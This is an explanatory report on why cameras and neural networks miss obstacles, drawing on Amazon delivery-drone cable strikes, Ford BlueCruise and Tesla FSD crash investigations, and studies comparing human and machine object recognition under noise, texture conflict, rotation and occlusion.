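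The next cable strike, on 20 November 2026, was more serious. At about 4:30 pm, an MK30 dropped a bottle of shampoo in Jim Brennan's backyard in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit. As the drone rose, it hit a fibre-optic cable and lost a propeller, then crashed onto a neighbour's garage and got tangled in power lines. The electricity company had to switch off a line to the house, and recovering the drone took about three hours, according to Infobae's *Un dron de Amazon chocó contra un garaje durante una entrega* (2026). Nobody was injured.

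The FAA is investigating. WOWO's *NTSB gathering information after Amazon delivery drone crashes onto Michigan garage* reports that on 25 November the NTSB was gathering information but had not decided whether to open a formal investigation. Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* (2026) describes both agencies as investigating. Neither agency seemed to have published a cause by early December.

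Light is harder to rule out as a cause in Michigan than in Arizona. The drone hit the cable a little over half an hour before sunset, when the sun was low and a thin cable might have had little contrast. But the Waco drone hit a similar cable in the middle of the day, so this kind of accident can happen without poor light.

Both drones hit the cable on the way up. In a normal delivery, the MK30 descends, drops the package from about 4 metres and climbs vertically. A drone that came straight down and went straight back up should have hit the cable during the descent or missed it both times. Each drone therefore probably moved sideways, perhaps by drifting in the wind or descending at an angle. None of the news reports explains this movement.

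They also don't explain how well the MK30's cameras cover the space above the drone. A camera that points down or forwards cannot detect a cable overhead, and ClearNav's designers blamed most collisions on similar blind spots.

### Why a camera can miss a wire

In the illustrative camera, a cable 10 millimetres thick at 20 metres covers

320 × 0.01 / 20 = 0.16 pixels.

The cable doesn't fill a whole pixel until the drone is 3.2 metres away. At its top speed, the MK30 would cover that distance in a tenth of a second. A drone climbing at 3 metres per second would take about one second, which is enough time to stop if its camera points at the cable and its software responds quickly.

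A cable thinner than a pixel can still show up in the image, depending on what is behind it. If a cable with a brightness of 20 covers 16 per cent of a pixel, and the sky behind it has a brightness of 200, the pixel's brightness is about 171, clearly darker than the sky. Against a hedge with a brightness of 60, the same cable lowers the pixel's brightness only to about 54. Leaves differ from one another by more than that, so the cable is easily lost among them. A cable is therefore harder for a drone to see from above, against a garden, than from below, against the sky.

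Software can use a wire's length to make up for its thinness. Averaging 100 pixels along a straight line reduces random noise by a factor of ten, so a faint line may be detectable even if no single pixel on it stands out. A neural network can learn to do something similar if its training images include enough wires. But many systems shrink the image first to save computing time. Halving the image's width to 320 pixels halves the distance at which the cable fills a pixel, to 1.6 metres.

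Detecting the line is only half of the task, because the drone also has to know how far away it is. Two cameras side by side can measure distance from disparity, the difference in an object's position between the two images:

disparity = 320 × B / Z

B is the distance between the cameras. If they are 10 centimetres apart, an object 3.2 metres away shifts by 10 pixels between the two images. The software finds this shift by taking a patch from one image and searching the same row of the other for the best match.

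This works well for a vertical pole. A row of the image that crosses the pole might have brightnesses of 200, 200, 60 and 200, and only one shift lines up the dark pixels. It fails for a wire that runs parallel to the line between the cameras, because the wire lies along the row. The brightnesses are 60, 60, 60 and 60 in both images, so every shift fits equally well. Ingenuity's software would have had the same difficulty measuring movement along a straight sand ripple. A third camera above or below the other two can solve the problem, because the wire appears in a different row of its image.

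The background can also hide a wire from stereo software. In a patch of 7 by 7 pixels, a wire one pixel wide takes up 7 of the 49 pixels. If the rest of the patch shows a textured tree 15 metres behind the wire, the best match may line up the tree instead of the wire. The software then records the tree's distance and leaves the wire out of the depth image.

Comparing images from one moving camera doesn't help much when a drone climbs straight towards a cable, because whatever lies straight ahead hardly moves in the image. The parts of the cable further out do move, but only along its length, so the cable looks almost the same in every image, apart from getting slightly thicker.

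Some drones do avoid thin obstacles at close range, as AsterNav did with a 6.35-millimetre rope in the dark.

Amazon has known about the problem since at least 2019, when its chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, named clotheslines and power lines among the things its drones could encounter and said they would use many sensors to avoid crashing, according to Fortune (2019). Amazon's account of its safety testing lists obstacles in a customer's backyard among the hazards it prepares for, but the cable strikes show that this preparation was not always enough.

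### What a person infers from a pole and a house

Brennan had gone outside to watch the delivery. "All of a sudden, I realized it's under a wire," he said, as quoted by Mint. He expected the drone to rise under the wire, and it did.

Part of his advantage was eyesight. At 20 metres, a 10-millimetre cable spans about 1.7 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree). A person with normal vision can make out details of about one arcminute, while each pixel near the centre of the illustrative camera covers almost 11. A person in the yard could therefore see a cable that the camera would barely record. A camera with more pixels would remove some of the person's advantage.

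Brennan also understood that drones go back up after a delivery and that an overhead wire would be in the way. He presumably knew where the cables in his own yard were, but a stranger could have guessed, since a utility pole at the back of a garden usually has cables running to the nearby houses. A person who sees the pole and a connection box on a wall will expect a cable between them, even if it is invisible against the trees.

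Software could use the same clue. A pole 25 centimetres wide covers 4 pixels at 20 metres, 25 times as many as the cable. The drone could stay out of the strip between each pole and the nearest houses, whether or not it detected a cable there. The drone would reject some safe places to deliver, but that seems acceptable. This rule would not help with a cable strung between two houses, and the drone would need to recognise poles reliably in a new town.

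Human understanding also has limits. Brennan realised the danger only when the drone was already under the wire. Helicopter pilots, who know about cables and can see far better than this camera, sometimes hit them. The person in charge of a delivery drone may be unable to see a wire at all. GAO's *Drone Deliveries Expected to Increase Substantially As Concerns About Safety Remain* (2026) explains that commercial drones often fly out of their pilot's sight, so the pilot relies on other means to avoid collisions.

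A map could give the drone the positions of cables before it arrives, but satellite images are too coarse to make one from. Each pixel in the sharpest commercial images covers about 30 centimetres of ground, so a 10-millimetre cable takes up only about 3 per cent of a pixel's width. Someone would have to survey the yards from closer range or get records from the companies that own the cables, and the map would still miss any cable put up afterwards.

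Michael Healander runs Airspace Link, which helps coordinate drone traffic for operators including Amazon. He acknowledged to WXYZ that some places "aren't mapped well enough" and suggested "more detection on the aircraft itself" to prevent another such crash. After the crane collisions, Amazon had instead added more human inspections. The different remedies make some sense, because an inspector can see a crane from a distant rooftop but a survey crew can't check every backyard before every delivery. Neither is enough alone, since a crane can go up between inspections and a wire can be too thin for the camera to detect.

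### Crashes caused by altitude sensors

Two of Amazon's MK30 drones crashed in December 2024 at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, during tests of new software. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), false lidar readings caused the software to register the drones as landed and switch off their propellers. More training images of cranes and cables would not have prevented these crashes, because the error was in measuring height above the ground, not in detecting obstacles.

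Accounts differ on why the readings were false. A Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal and based on NTSB documents says a software update had made the sensors easier for rain to confuse. FLYING says that, according to the NTSB's final report, there was no rain in the area that day. Three people familiar with the drone told Bloomberg that an earlier model had a backup sensor that might have prevented the crashes. Amazon called Bloomberg's report misleading and rejected the assumption that a system it had replaced would have prevented an accident.

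Amazon stopped all its drone deliveries from January to April 2025 after finding that desert dust in Arizona could interfere with the drones' altitude sensors. As in many of the cases of bad light, a change in the surroundings affected a sensor, but the problem did not involve recognising objects.

Two other test accidents are less informative. In September 2024, two drones collided at Pendleton during a test of flight with a failed engine. Another drone crashed there on 21 February 2025, and the NTSB's *Amazon MK30, N265PA, accident occurred on February 21, 2025* (2025) classifies it as a collision with terrain or an object.

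In February 2026 an MK30 also hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas. Amazon told FOX Business that it was still investigating the cause (*Amazon Prime Air drone crashes into Texas apartment building*), so the early reports cannot show whether the drone's vision was at fault.

### Why 6,000 deliveries a day do not give a crash rate

Amazon says it now delivers nearly 6,000 packages a day by drone and has delivered hundreds of thousands in 2026. Two MK30 crashes made the news that year, in Richardson and Huntington Woods. Dividing those two crashes by the number of deliveries would give an almost useless estimate of the crash rate.

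"Hundreds of thousands" of deliveries could mean 200,000 or 900,000, so two crashes would be one in 100,000 deliveries or one in 450,000. Chance adds even more uncertainty because there were so few crashes. For two crashes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the expected number is about 0.24 to 7.2. Combining both uncertainties gives a range from one crash in 28,000 deliveries to one in 3.7 million. At 6,000 deliveries a day, that would be anywhere from one crash every five days to one in nearly two years.

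Even this range assumes that the news covered every crash. The FAA told WXYZ that operators must report incidents involving serious injury or more than $500 of property damage, not counting damage to the drone. Operators therefore don't have to report a crash that damages only the drone. Unnamed sources also told the station about an earlier Prime Air emergency in Michigan, which Amazon has not confirmed. A count of near misses with cables would be more useful than a count of crashes, but Amazon does not seem to publish one.

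The figure for daily deliveries does not apply to the whole year either. At 6,000 a day, Amazon would deliver about 2.2 million packages a year, far more than it reports, so the daily number must have been much lower for much of 2026. Even a rough estimate is impossible for 2025, when drones hit the crane and the Waco cable, because as of that November Amazon had not updated its delivery count since passing 100 in 2023, according to FLYING.

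A reliable average would also be a poor guide to how safely the drones will fly in a new town. Ars Technica's *Amazon aims for delivery drones to reach 500 US neighborhoods* (2026) reports that Amazon planned to expand its service sixfold during 2026, to nearly 500 cities and towns, including areas around Chicago, Cleveland and Atlanta. Many newer American suburbs have underground cables, while older ones often have overhead cables. Thousands of safe deliveries over yards without overhead cables are weak evidence that the same drone can climb safely out of a yard with them.

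## Driver-assistance crashes at night and in glare

Neither Amazon nor the US authorities have published what the delivery drones' cameras detected. Two fatal crashes of Ford cars in 2024 are better documented. Both cars were steering themselves at night when they hit stopped vehicles, and one of them saved camera images and software readings from the last two seconds before impact. These show that the camera captured the stopped car but the software did not treat it as a threat.

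The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating a different failure in Tesla cars. It suspects that their software does not detect in time when glare, fog or dust has degraded the cameras' view.

### Two stopped cars at night

Both Fords were 2022 Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed on mapped highways while the driver's hands are off the wheel. The driver must still watch the road and take over when necessary. The car has five radars and two cameras, one facing forward and one that monitors the driver's eyes. The details below come from NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

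| | San Antonio, 24 February 2024 | Philadelphia, 3 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 9:48 pm | 3:16 am |
| Light | Street lamps lit all the lanes | Little direct light, between two lamps |
| Speed | 74.7 mph (limit 70) | 72.4 mph (limit 45, in roadworks) |
| Obstacle | A Honda stopped in the centre lane | A Hyundai stopped behind a Toyota in the left lane |
| Longest possible view | About 400 metres, or 12 seconds | At least 160 metres, or 5 seconds |
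| Deaths | 1 | 2 |

Neither the cars nor their drivers braked or steered away. The San Antonio driver spent most of the last five seconds before the crash looking at the navigation screen, and the final glance at the road lasted 0.2 seconds. The car had given two warnings in the last half minute, but a glance that short was enough to reset its timer.

The Philadelphia driver had an estimated blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, above the legal standard of 0.08. The driver was also holding what looked like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Because the phone was in line with the road, the monitoring software classified the driver as attentive with high confidence.

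The NTSB gives the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes. For the San Antonio crash, it also lists the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor.

### The last two seconds in Philadelphia

The San Antonio car saved no camera or radar data from the crash, possibly because it lost power, so we can't tell whether its sensors detected the Honda. The Philadelphia car recorded the combined output of its camera and radar five times a second.

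| Time before impact | Approximate distance to the Hyundai | Software's reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 to 1.8 s | 64 to 57 m | A moving vehicle 71 m ahead, to the right |
| 1.6 to 0.6 s | 51 to 19 m | No vehicle |
| 0.4 s | 15 m | A stationary vehicle, confidence 0 out of 5 |
| Last 0.2 s | 8 m or less | Collision warning requested |

The moving vehicle was probably another car that had just swerved around the Hyundai. It may have blocked the Ford's view earlier, but two seconds before impact it was already in the next lane. A car braking at 1 g from 71 mph needs about 57 metres to stop, including the distance it travels while braking force builds up. If the software had recognised the Hyundai at 64 metres and braked at once, the Ford could just have stopped in time. Braking one second before impact would only have slowed it to about 50 mph.

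The forward camera's software never reported a threat, but an image saved one second before impact shows the Hyundai about 30 metres away, with what looks like a person beside it. Investigators could make out the car even though the saved copy is only 160 pixels wide. The sensor had therefore captured the car, and the fault lay in the software. The published data do not show whether the software failed to detect the Hyundai or detected it but did not class it as a threat.

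The NTSB thinks the detection at 0.4 seconds most likely came from the radar, because the camera reported no threat. Emergency braking required a confidence of 5, so the car did not brake.

### Why cars discount stationary objects

Radar measures how fast an object is getting closer. When a car is travelling at 72 mph, a slower car ahead stands out because it approaches at, say, 20 mph. A stopped car approaches at 72 mph, as does every sign, bridge and barrier, so the radar can't distinguish them by speed. Many car radars also measure direction too coarsely to separate these objects. For example, a radar beam 4 degrees wide would cover 7 metres at a distance of 100 metres, almost two lanes.

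Suppose a car passes 1,000 harmless stationary objects for every stopped vehicle in its lane. If the radar software misclassifies 1 per cent of these objects as obstacles, the car will brake needlessly ten times for every stopped vehicle it meets. Sudden braking on a highway can cause a crash.

Requiring the camera to agree with the radar prevents most false alarms. If the camera software independently makes the same mistake 1 per cent of the time, there will be only one false alarm for every ten real emergencies. But the car will also miss more real obstacles. If each sensor detects 95 per cent of stopped cars by day, both will detect the same car about 90 per cent of the time. If the camera detects only 50 per cent in the dark, that figure falls to about 48 per cent. Under this rule, radar cannot make up for what the camera misses at night.

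BlueCruise had two limits of this kind. One was in its adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead. Ford designed it to ignore stationary vehicles when the car was traveling above 65 mph, to avoid false alarms. The owner's manual did not specifically mention this. Even with a perfect camera, the cruise control would not have slowed the car for the Hyundai.

Emergency braking for vehicles had no such speed limit, but it needed high confidence from the combined sensors. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems to reach that confidence for a stationary car at night and highway speed. Removing the 65 mph rule would not have been enough, because the software would still have needed to recognise the stopped car.

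The Mach-E had done well in standard safety tests, but the tests with stopped cars went no faster than about 50 mph. The results were weak evidence of how it would perform on a dark highway at 72 mph, much as drones' success in familiar layouts was weak evidence of how they would fly in new ones.

From September 2029, a new US standard will require most new cars to have automatic emergency braking that avoids hitting a stopped car at up to 62 mph and at least activates at up to about 90 mph, including at night. The NTSB estimates that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit at about 39 mph if it began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. According to a study it cites, the lower impact speed would cut the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

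### Nine Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates on highways and ordinary roads, with a driver supervising. It uses only cameras to detect what is ahead. NHTSA began investigating FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. In one, a 2021 Model Y killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

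On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, usually the last stage before it closes a case or seeks a recall. It now counts nine crashes, including one fatal crash and one involving an injury. NHTSA (2026) estimates that the investigation covers 3.2 million vehicles.

The alleged defect is the software's failure to detect when glare impairs the cameras and warn the driver, rather than the impairment itself. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) states that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's records revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

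Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because the agency has not published how far these cars drove in poor visibility. The agency also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

Tesla began working on an update to its detection of poor visibility in June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

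In April 2025 Tesla said it had developed "direct photon-counting", which it says eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. If this means using the sensor's raw readings, it could recover detail that ordinary image processing discards, but not from overexposed pixels. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know which cars had the change.

NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests on 2 July 2026. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. It also asks whether several public statements are accurate, including Elon Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions". Tesla's reply was due on 12 August. By late 2026, neither a reply nor a recall for this defect seemed to be public.

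### Noticing bad vision in time

A car with poor vision can still drive safely if it detects the problem and slows down enough. It has to be able to stop within the distance at which it can detect an obstacle:

distance = v · t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed, t the delay before braking and a the deceleration. Suppose fog cuts the detection distance to 50 metres and the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the software reacts in half a second, the highest safe speed is about 48 mph.

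If the car relies on its driver to brake, the delay is longer. In a simulator study cited by the NTSB, drivers who had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of two seconds to respond to a hazard. With that delay, the highest safe speed falls to about 34 mph. An alert in the last second before a crash is too late for most people. Handing control to the driver therefore works only if the car detects the fog well before any obstacle appears in it.

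Fog and glare are hard to detect because the software can produce the same empty list of vehicles whether it missed a car or the road was clear. Even without fog, the Philadelphia Ford's software failed to report the Hyundai as a threat while its checks for a blocked camera gave normal readings. A check for dirt on the lens cannot detect that kind of error. Swift's filter could be overconfident in glare for a similar reason.

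Some signs of bad vision are easier to measure. Software can count the pixels at the sensor's upper limit, and it can check whether distant lane markings have lost contrast or tracked vehicles have vanished without leaving the road.

Tesla seems to use learned vision to recognise bad visibility, at least in part. NHTSA has asked for the training data behind a "Vision Failsafe" and its successor, including the number of examples with fog, glare and airborne dust. A network trained this way can fail on a kind of dust or glare missing from its training data. It also has to balance false alarms, which make the car brake for nothing and teach drivers to ignore its alerts, against alerts that come too late. The agency has also asked how often each error occurs.

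A car that brakes hard in fog may be hit from behind, so it would need to detect the fog early enough to slow gradually.

### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021. In messages published in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), Musk argued that "radar actually reduces signal/noise" once vision is good enough. He conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no such radar existed. Electrek says such radar is now widely available.

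Adding radar or lidar to a camera can help because the sensors fail in different conditions. Radar emits its own radio waves, so glare does not affect it, and fog and dust affect it much less than they affect a camera. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in darkness, though thick fog scatters that light.

The Philadelphia crash supports part of each argument. The radar was probably the first sensor to detect the Hyundai, which is a reason to have one. But it did so only 0.4 seconds before impact, and the software did not rely on it, partly because ordinary radar produces the false alarms that Musk complained about. An extra sensor helps only if it detects the obstacle early and the software can act on its signal when the camera misses it. High-resolution radar could help with both because it can better separate a car in the lane from a bridge above it.

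One of NHTSA's requests concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras in these crashes. Electrek infers from the title that the document almost certainly shows radar detecting things that cameras miss. That is plausible, but the document is not public, and its title is weak evidence of its contents.

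In October 2026 Tesla extended the hours of its robotaxis in Austin from 10 pm to 11 pm. Musk wrote that the main remaining problem was to avoid "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark" (quoted in Potter, *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*). Restricting the hours is a crude but sensible answer to poor night vision, because it doesn't depend on the car noticing that it can't see well.

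Tesla's competitor Waymo runs about 4,000 driverless cars around the clock. Its latest system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, according to Digital Trends' *Elon Musk says Tesla Robotaxi still struggles to see pets at night*. This is good evidence that a company can run a night service with several kinds of sensor, but not that the sensors solve the problem Musk described. Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp* notes that Waymo cars have also hit pets, injuring or killing them. A fair comparison would need the number of animals each company's cars hit per mile at night, and would have to account for differences in the companies' software, maps and experience.

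### Which human drivers to compare with

The two Ford crashes tell us almost nothing about what human eyes can detect at night. Both drivers had time to avoid the cars they hit, but one was reading a screen and the other was drunk and probably using a phone. The common argument for cameras alone, that people drive using only their eyes, therefore depends on which drivers are used for comparison.

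The drivers ahead of them are a better guide to how well people recognise stopped cars. In San Antonio, a driver without cruise control changed lanes a little faster than usual and avoided the Honda. In Philadelphia, the driver ahead also avoided the stopped cars, but then lost control and hit the barriers. Both recognised in time that a car was stationary, but two drivers are too few to estimate how often people do.

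Attentive people also miss things they don't expect. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which people briefly viewed road scenes, only 1 per cent of which contained a hazard. They missed 57 per cent of the sudden, obvious hazards. Drivers on a nearly empty highway at 3 am also have little reason to expect a stopped car, though they can normally see it for longer.

Average crash rates reflect how drivers behave as well as how well they see. About 30 per cent of US road deaths from 2020 to 2023 occurred in crashes involving alcohol impairment. Alcohol can't impair a computer, so a computer could cause fewer deaths than the average driver and still be worse than a sober driver at recognising a stopped car in the dark.

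NHTSA has asked Tesla for video from crashes involving its cars. Showing this video to attentive people, mixed with footage of many uneventful drives, would give a fairer comparison between human and machine vision and help separate software errors from the limits of the cameras.

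## Experiments comparing object recognition in people and networks

Researchers can compare human and machine vision by giving people and neural networks the same images. In a typical experiment, a person sees a photograph for a fraction of a second and picks a category, a network classifies the same photograph, and the researchers count the correct answers from each.

Object understanding means recognising a thing when the light or angle changes or when something partly covers it, and knowing what it is likely to do. No single experiment covers all of this, but researchers have tested several parts. The best networks now match or beat people on many noisy or faded images and come close on overall shape. In 2024, unusual poses were still hard for networks trained only to process images. The experiments below don't test whether a network can predict what an object will do next.

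Many of the networks in these experiments trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories.

### How a shortcut scores 95 per cent

Suppose a collection has 100 photographs of cows and 100 of camels. Ninety-five of the cows stand on grass and five on sand, while 95 of the camels stand on sand and five on grass. A classifier that answers "cow" for a green background and "camel" for a yellow one gets 190 of the 200 right, or 95 per cent. It would score about the same on new photographs from the same source, so an ordinary test would not reveal the problem. If 95 of the cows stood on sand and 95 of the camels on grass instead, the classifier would get only 10 of the 200 right, or 5 per cent.

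Suppose the network could instead learn a rule based on the animals' outlines, which is right 90 per cent of the time on any background. Training favours whichever rule scores better on the training photographs, so it favours the colour rule, which is right for 95 per cent of them. More photographs with the same pairing of animal and background would not change this, but photographs of cows on beaches and camels in parks would, because they lower the colour rule's score without affecting the outline rule's.

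Real networks can combine many such cues, which makes their shortcuts harder to find. The road-depth network that treated a dark edge on the ground as an obstacle had probably learned that shortcut from the shadows under cars.

### Noise, contrast and colour

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) tested how well people and networks recognise objects in degraded images. The researchers altered photographs in 12 ways and collected 82,880 human answers. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern to limit further visual processing. They then chose from 16 categories, such as dog and car, so random guessing would be correct 6.25 per cent of the time.

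Three standard networks did about as well as people on greyscale and false-colour images. People did slightly better at low contrast, and much better with noise, blur and rotation. When the noise was strong, one network classified almost every image as a bottle.

The researchers then trained new networks on the altered images. Each network beat people on the alteration it had trained on, but this training often did not help with other alterations. Uniform noise changes every pixel's brightness by a random amount, while salt-and-pepper noise turns some pixels black or white. A network trained on either kind scored close to chance on the other. Even networks trained on eight kinds of alteration scored 11 to 14 per cent on the kind of noise left out of their training, while a network trained on that noise scored above 70 per cent. The researchers did not formally test people on salt-and-pepper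 noise, but informal comparisons suggested that people would find it about as hard as uniform noise.

Three years later, the results looked much better for networks. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 52 networks and 90 people on 17 sets of altered images. The best networks were more accurate than people on 12 of the sets, including uniform noise, low contrast and false colour. People were still more accurate on blurred images, sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, and images that combined one object's shape with another's texture.

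The biggest improvement came from training on more images, not from new types of network. The networks with the most data trained on 14 million to 940 million images, compared with 1.3 million for a standard ImageNet network. One of them, Noisy Student, used 300 million and beat people by a large margin overall.

The two studies together suggest that training a network on a very large collection of ordinary photographs prepares it for unfamiliar noise better than training it on a few artificial distortions. The comparison is rough because the networks also differed in other ways.

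These experiments cover only some of the effects of light on a drone's camera. Reduced contrast resembles haze, and random noise loosely resembles a dim frame. The gap in accuracy between people and networks has closed for both, at least when people had only 200 milliseconds to look. People were still ahead in 2021 on blur, which affects every fast drone. None of the 17 sets included images with moved shadows, added glare or overexposed areas, so the results don't show whether a gap remains under those conditions.

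### Texture and overall shape

People can recognise a cat from its outline alone. To test whether networks can do the same, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made 1,280 images that each combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin (*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, 2018). Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, chose it 22.1 per cent of the time, and three other networks ranged from 17.2 to 42.9 per cent.

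Neither answer is wrong for an image like this, and the researchers told participants so. But a network that relies on texture may fail when snow, dust or darkness hides an object's surface. The networks also did much worse than people on silhouettes and edge drawings, which lack texture, although those images looked very different from anything in their training.

ImageNet itself encourages networks to use texture. The researchers tested a network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show most objects' shapes. Its five best guesses still included the right category for 70 per cent of ImageNet photographs.

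When the researchers replaced the textures in ImageNet images with those of random paintings and trained a ResNet-50 on the altered images, the share of its answers based on shape rose to 81 per cent. The network also recognised objects better under almost every distortion they tested except blur.

A network's share of shape answers can rise without the network getting better at recognising shape. Suppose a network gives the shape answer for 30 images in 100 and the texture answer for 70, a shape share of 30 per cent. Damaging its recognition of texture until it gives only 10 texture answers raises the shape share to 75 per cent (30 of 40), even though it still recognises the same 30 shapes.

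Doshi, Konkle and colleagues avoided this problem with picture puzzles in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025). An image generator produced sets of 16 square pieces that form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Because both pictures contain the same pieces, local texture can't distinguish them. A network scores a point only if it classifies both pictures correctly. With nine possible animals, guessing would succeed for one pair in 81.

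| Network | Pairs correct, out of 72 | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP (ViT-B/16), trained on images with text | 56 | 75.0% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labelled images | 17 | 76.4% |
| BagNet-33, limited to small patches | 4 | 61.3% |

The first two networks have the same basic design and almost the same ImageNet accuracy, but one solved more than three times as many puzzles. Training on painted textures had greatly raised the share of shape answers, but it had little or no effect on the puzzle score.

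Doshi and colleagues also examined how DINOv2, one of the better networks, solved the puzzles. DINOv2 divides an image into small patches and combines information from them over many layers. Its score fell sharply when the researchers restricted each patch in a middle layer to information from patches at most two steps away, but hardly changed when they excluded those nearby patches instead. The network therefore seems to rely on relations between distant parts of the image.

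People took the same test, with 750 milliseconds to view each picture, and the best of the 86 networks came close to their score. The gap between people and networks in recognizing overall shape is therefore small for the best networks but very large for many others. A drone builder could not tell how large a network's gap was from its ImageNet accuracy.

### Odd angles and cluttered rooms

Image-recognition networks can misclassify a familiar object, such as a school bus, when it is turned to an unusual angle. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested this by placing 3D models of 30 familiar objects, mostly vehicles, at random positions and angles in front of a virtual camera. Inception-v3, a standard network, had classified 83 per cent of views correctly when the objects were in ordinary poses. In random poses, its median accuracy across the objects was 3.09 per cent.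 Rotating an object by about 8 to 10 degrees from a correctly classified pose could be enough to cause an error.

The 3.09 per cent figure exaggerates the problem with angles, because some of the random positions were so far from the camera that the object was tiny, and others so close that it overflowed the frame. People would have failed on some of these images too, but Alcorn and colleagues did not test any people.

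The researchers also varied the light. The median difference in accuracy between an object's best and worst lighting was 2.29 percentage points, and they took this as a sign that poses cause trouble in any light. But accuracy was already so low that bad light could not have reduced it much further.

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, measured the missing human baseline. They showed 51 objects upright and rotated, on a plain background, and asked 24 people to choose between two names for each. With unlimited time, people were right for 98.9 per cent of the rotated objects. The best of five networks trained only for vision was right for 70.1 per cent. Guessing would score 50 per cent, so a network that recognised 40 per cent of the objects and guessed the rest would score about the same. All five networks were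 almost perfect on upright objects.

The researchers used another network, EfficientNet, to select the images, and it had misclassified nearly half of the rotated ones they chose. This could make networks in general look worse. But on the rotated images that EfficientNet had classified correctly, people still scored almost 100 per cent and the best of the five networks scored 82 per cent, so the selection does not explain the whole gap. One conversational model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored 97.7 per cent on the rotated objects, so not every kind of network has this difficulty.

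People needed time to recognise the rotated objects. When they saw the images for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, their accuracy on rotated objects fell close to that of the networks, while their accuracy on upright ones fell much less. With no time limit, they took two seconds on average, including the time to choose an answer. A racing drone flies 40 metres in two seconds, so a pilot at full speed could not use all of this advantage over the networks, though the operator of a slow inspection drone could.

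Barbu and colleagues published ObjectNet in 2019 to test object recognition in real photographs with clutter and odd angles. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), it contains 50,000 photographs in 313 categories, which crowd workers took against varied backgrounds and from varied viewpoints. Leading networks scored about 40 to 45 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet.

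Much of this drop came from the surroundings. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) reports that accuracy rose by about 20 to 30 points when networks received only the part of each photograph containing the object. At least 15 points of the drop remained, which fits other evidence that angles and unusual examples make objects harder for networks to recognize. The drop is the difference in networks' accuracy between two collections of photographs, so it does not measure a gap between networks and people.

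### Hidden parts and misplaced objects

In the interview *Challenges for AI visual recognition*, on the Kellman Lab's website, the psychologist Philip Kellman said that when an object is partly hidden, human vision works out which edges belong to it and which belong to whatever is in front, then fills in the missing outline. He considered this an unsolved problem for AI.

King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026), in *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, tested recognition of objects partly hidden by stripes. People saw a photograph of a partly hidden object for 150 milliseconds, then a whole object, and said whether the two objects were the same kind of thing.

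| Stripes on the first photograph | Human accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 93.0% |
| Black | 87.4% |
| In a colour from the object | 87.1% |
| In a colour from the background | 85.5% |

These averages slightly overstate human accuracy, because the researchers excluded participants who scored below 75 per cent overall. The networks' percentages aren't comparable with the human ones, because the networks had the harder task of choosing from 1,000 categories instead of answering "same" or "different". But the networks differed greatly from one another. ResNet-101, an older convolutional network, classified only 18 of the 80 objects correctly in every condition. A vision transformer classified 71 correctly in every condition, so the stripes can have had little effect on its accuracy.

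Newer networks therefore have little trouble naming an object covered by stripes, which is easier than working out the shape of its hidden parts. Stripes leave small pieces of the whole object visible, and a network may need only a few of them to find the category. A drone flying round a tree with a van parked behind it also needs to know how far the van extends on the other side, which the stripe test doesn't measure.

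The colour of the stripes affected people and older networks differently. People did worst when the stripes matched the background, perhaps because the matching colour acted as camouflage. The older convolutional networks did best with those stripes and worst with black ones. King and colleagues conclude that people also find object-coloured stripes harder than black ones, but that difference was only 0.3 percentage points and could easily be due to chance. Only the difference between background-coloured and black stripes was statistically significant.

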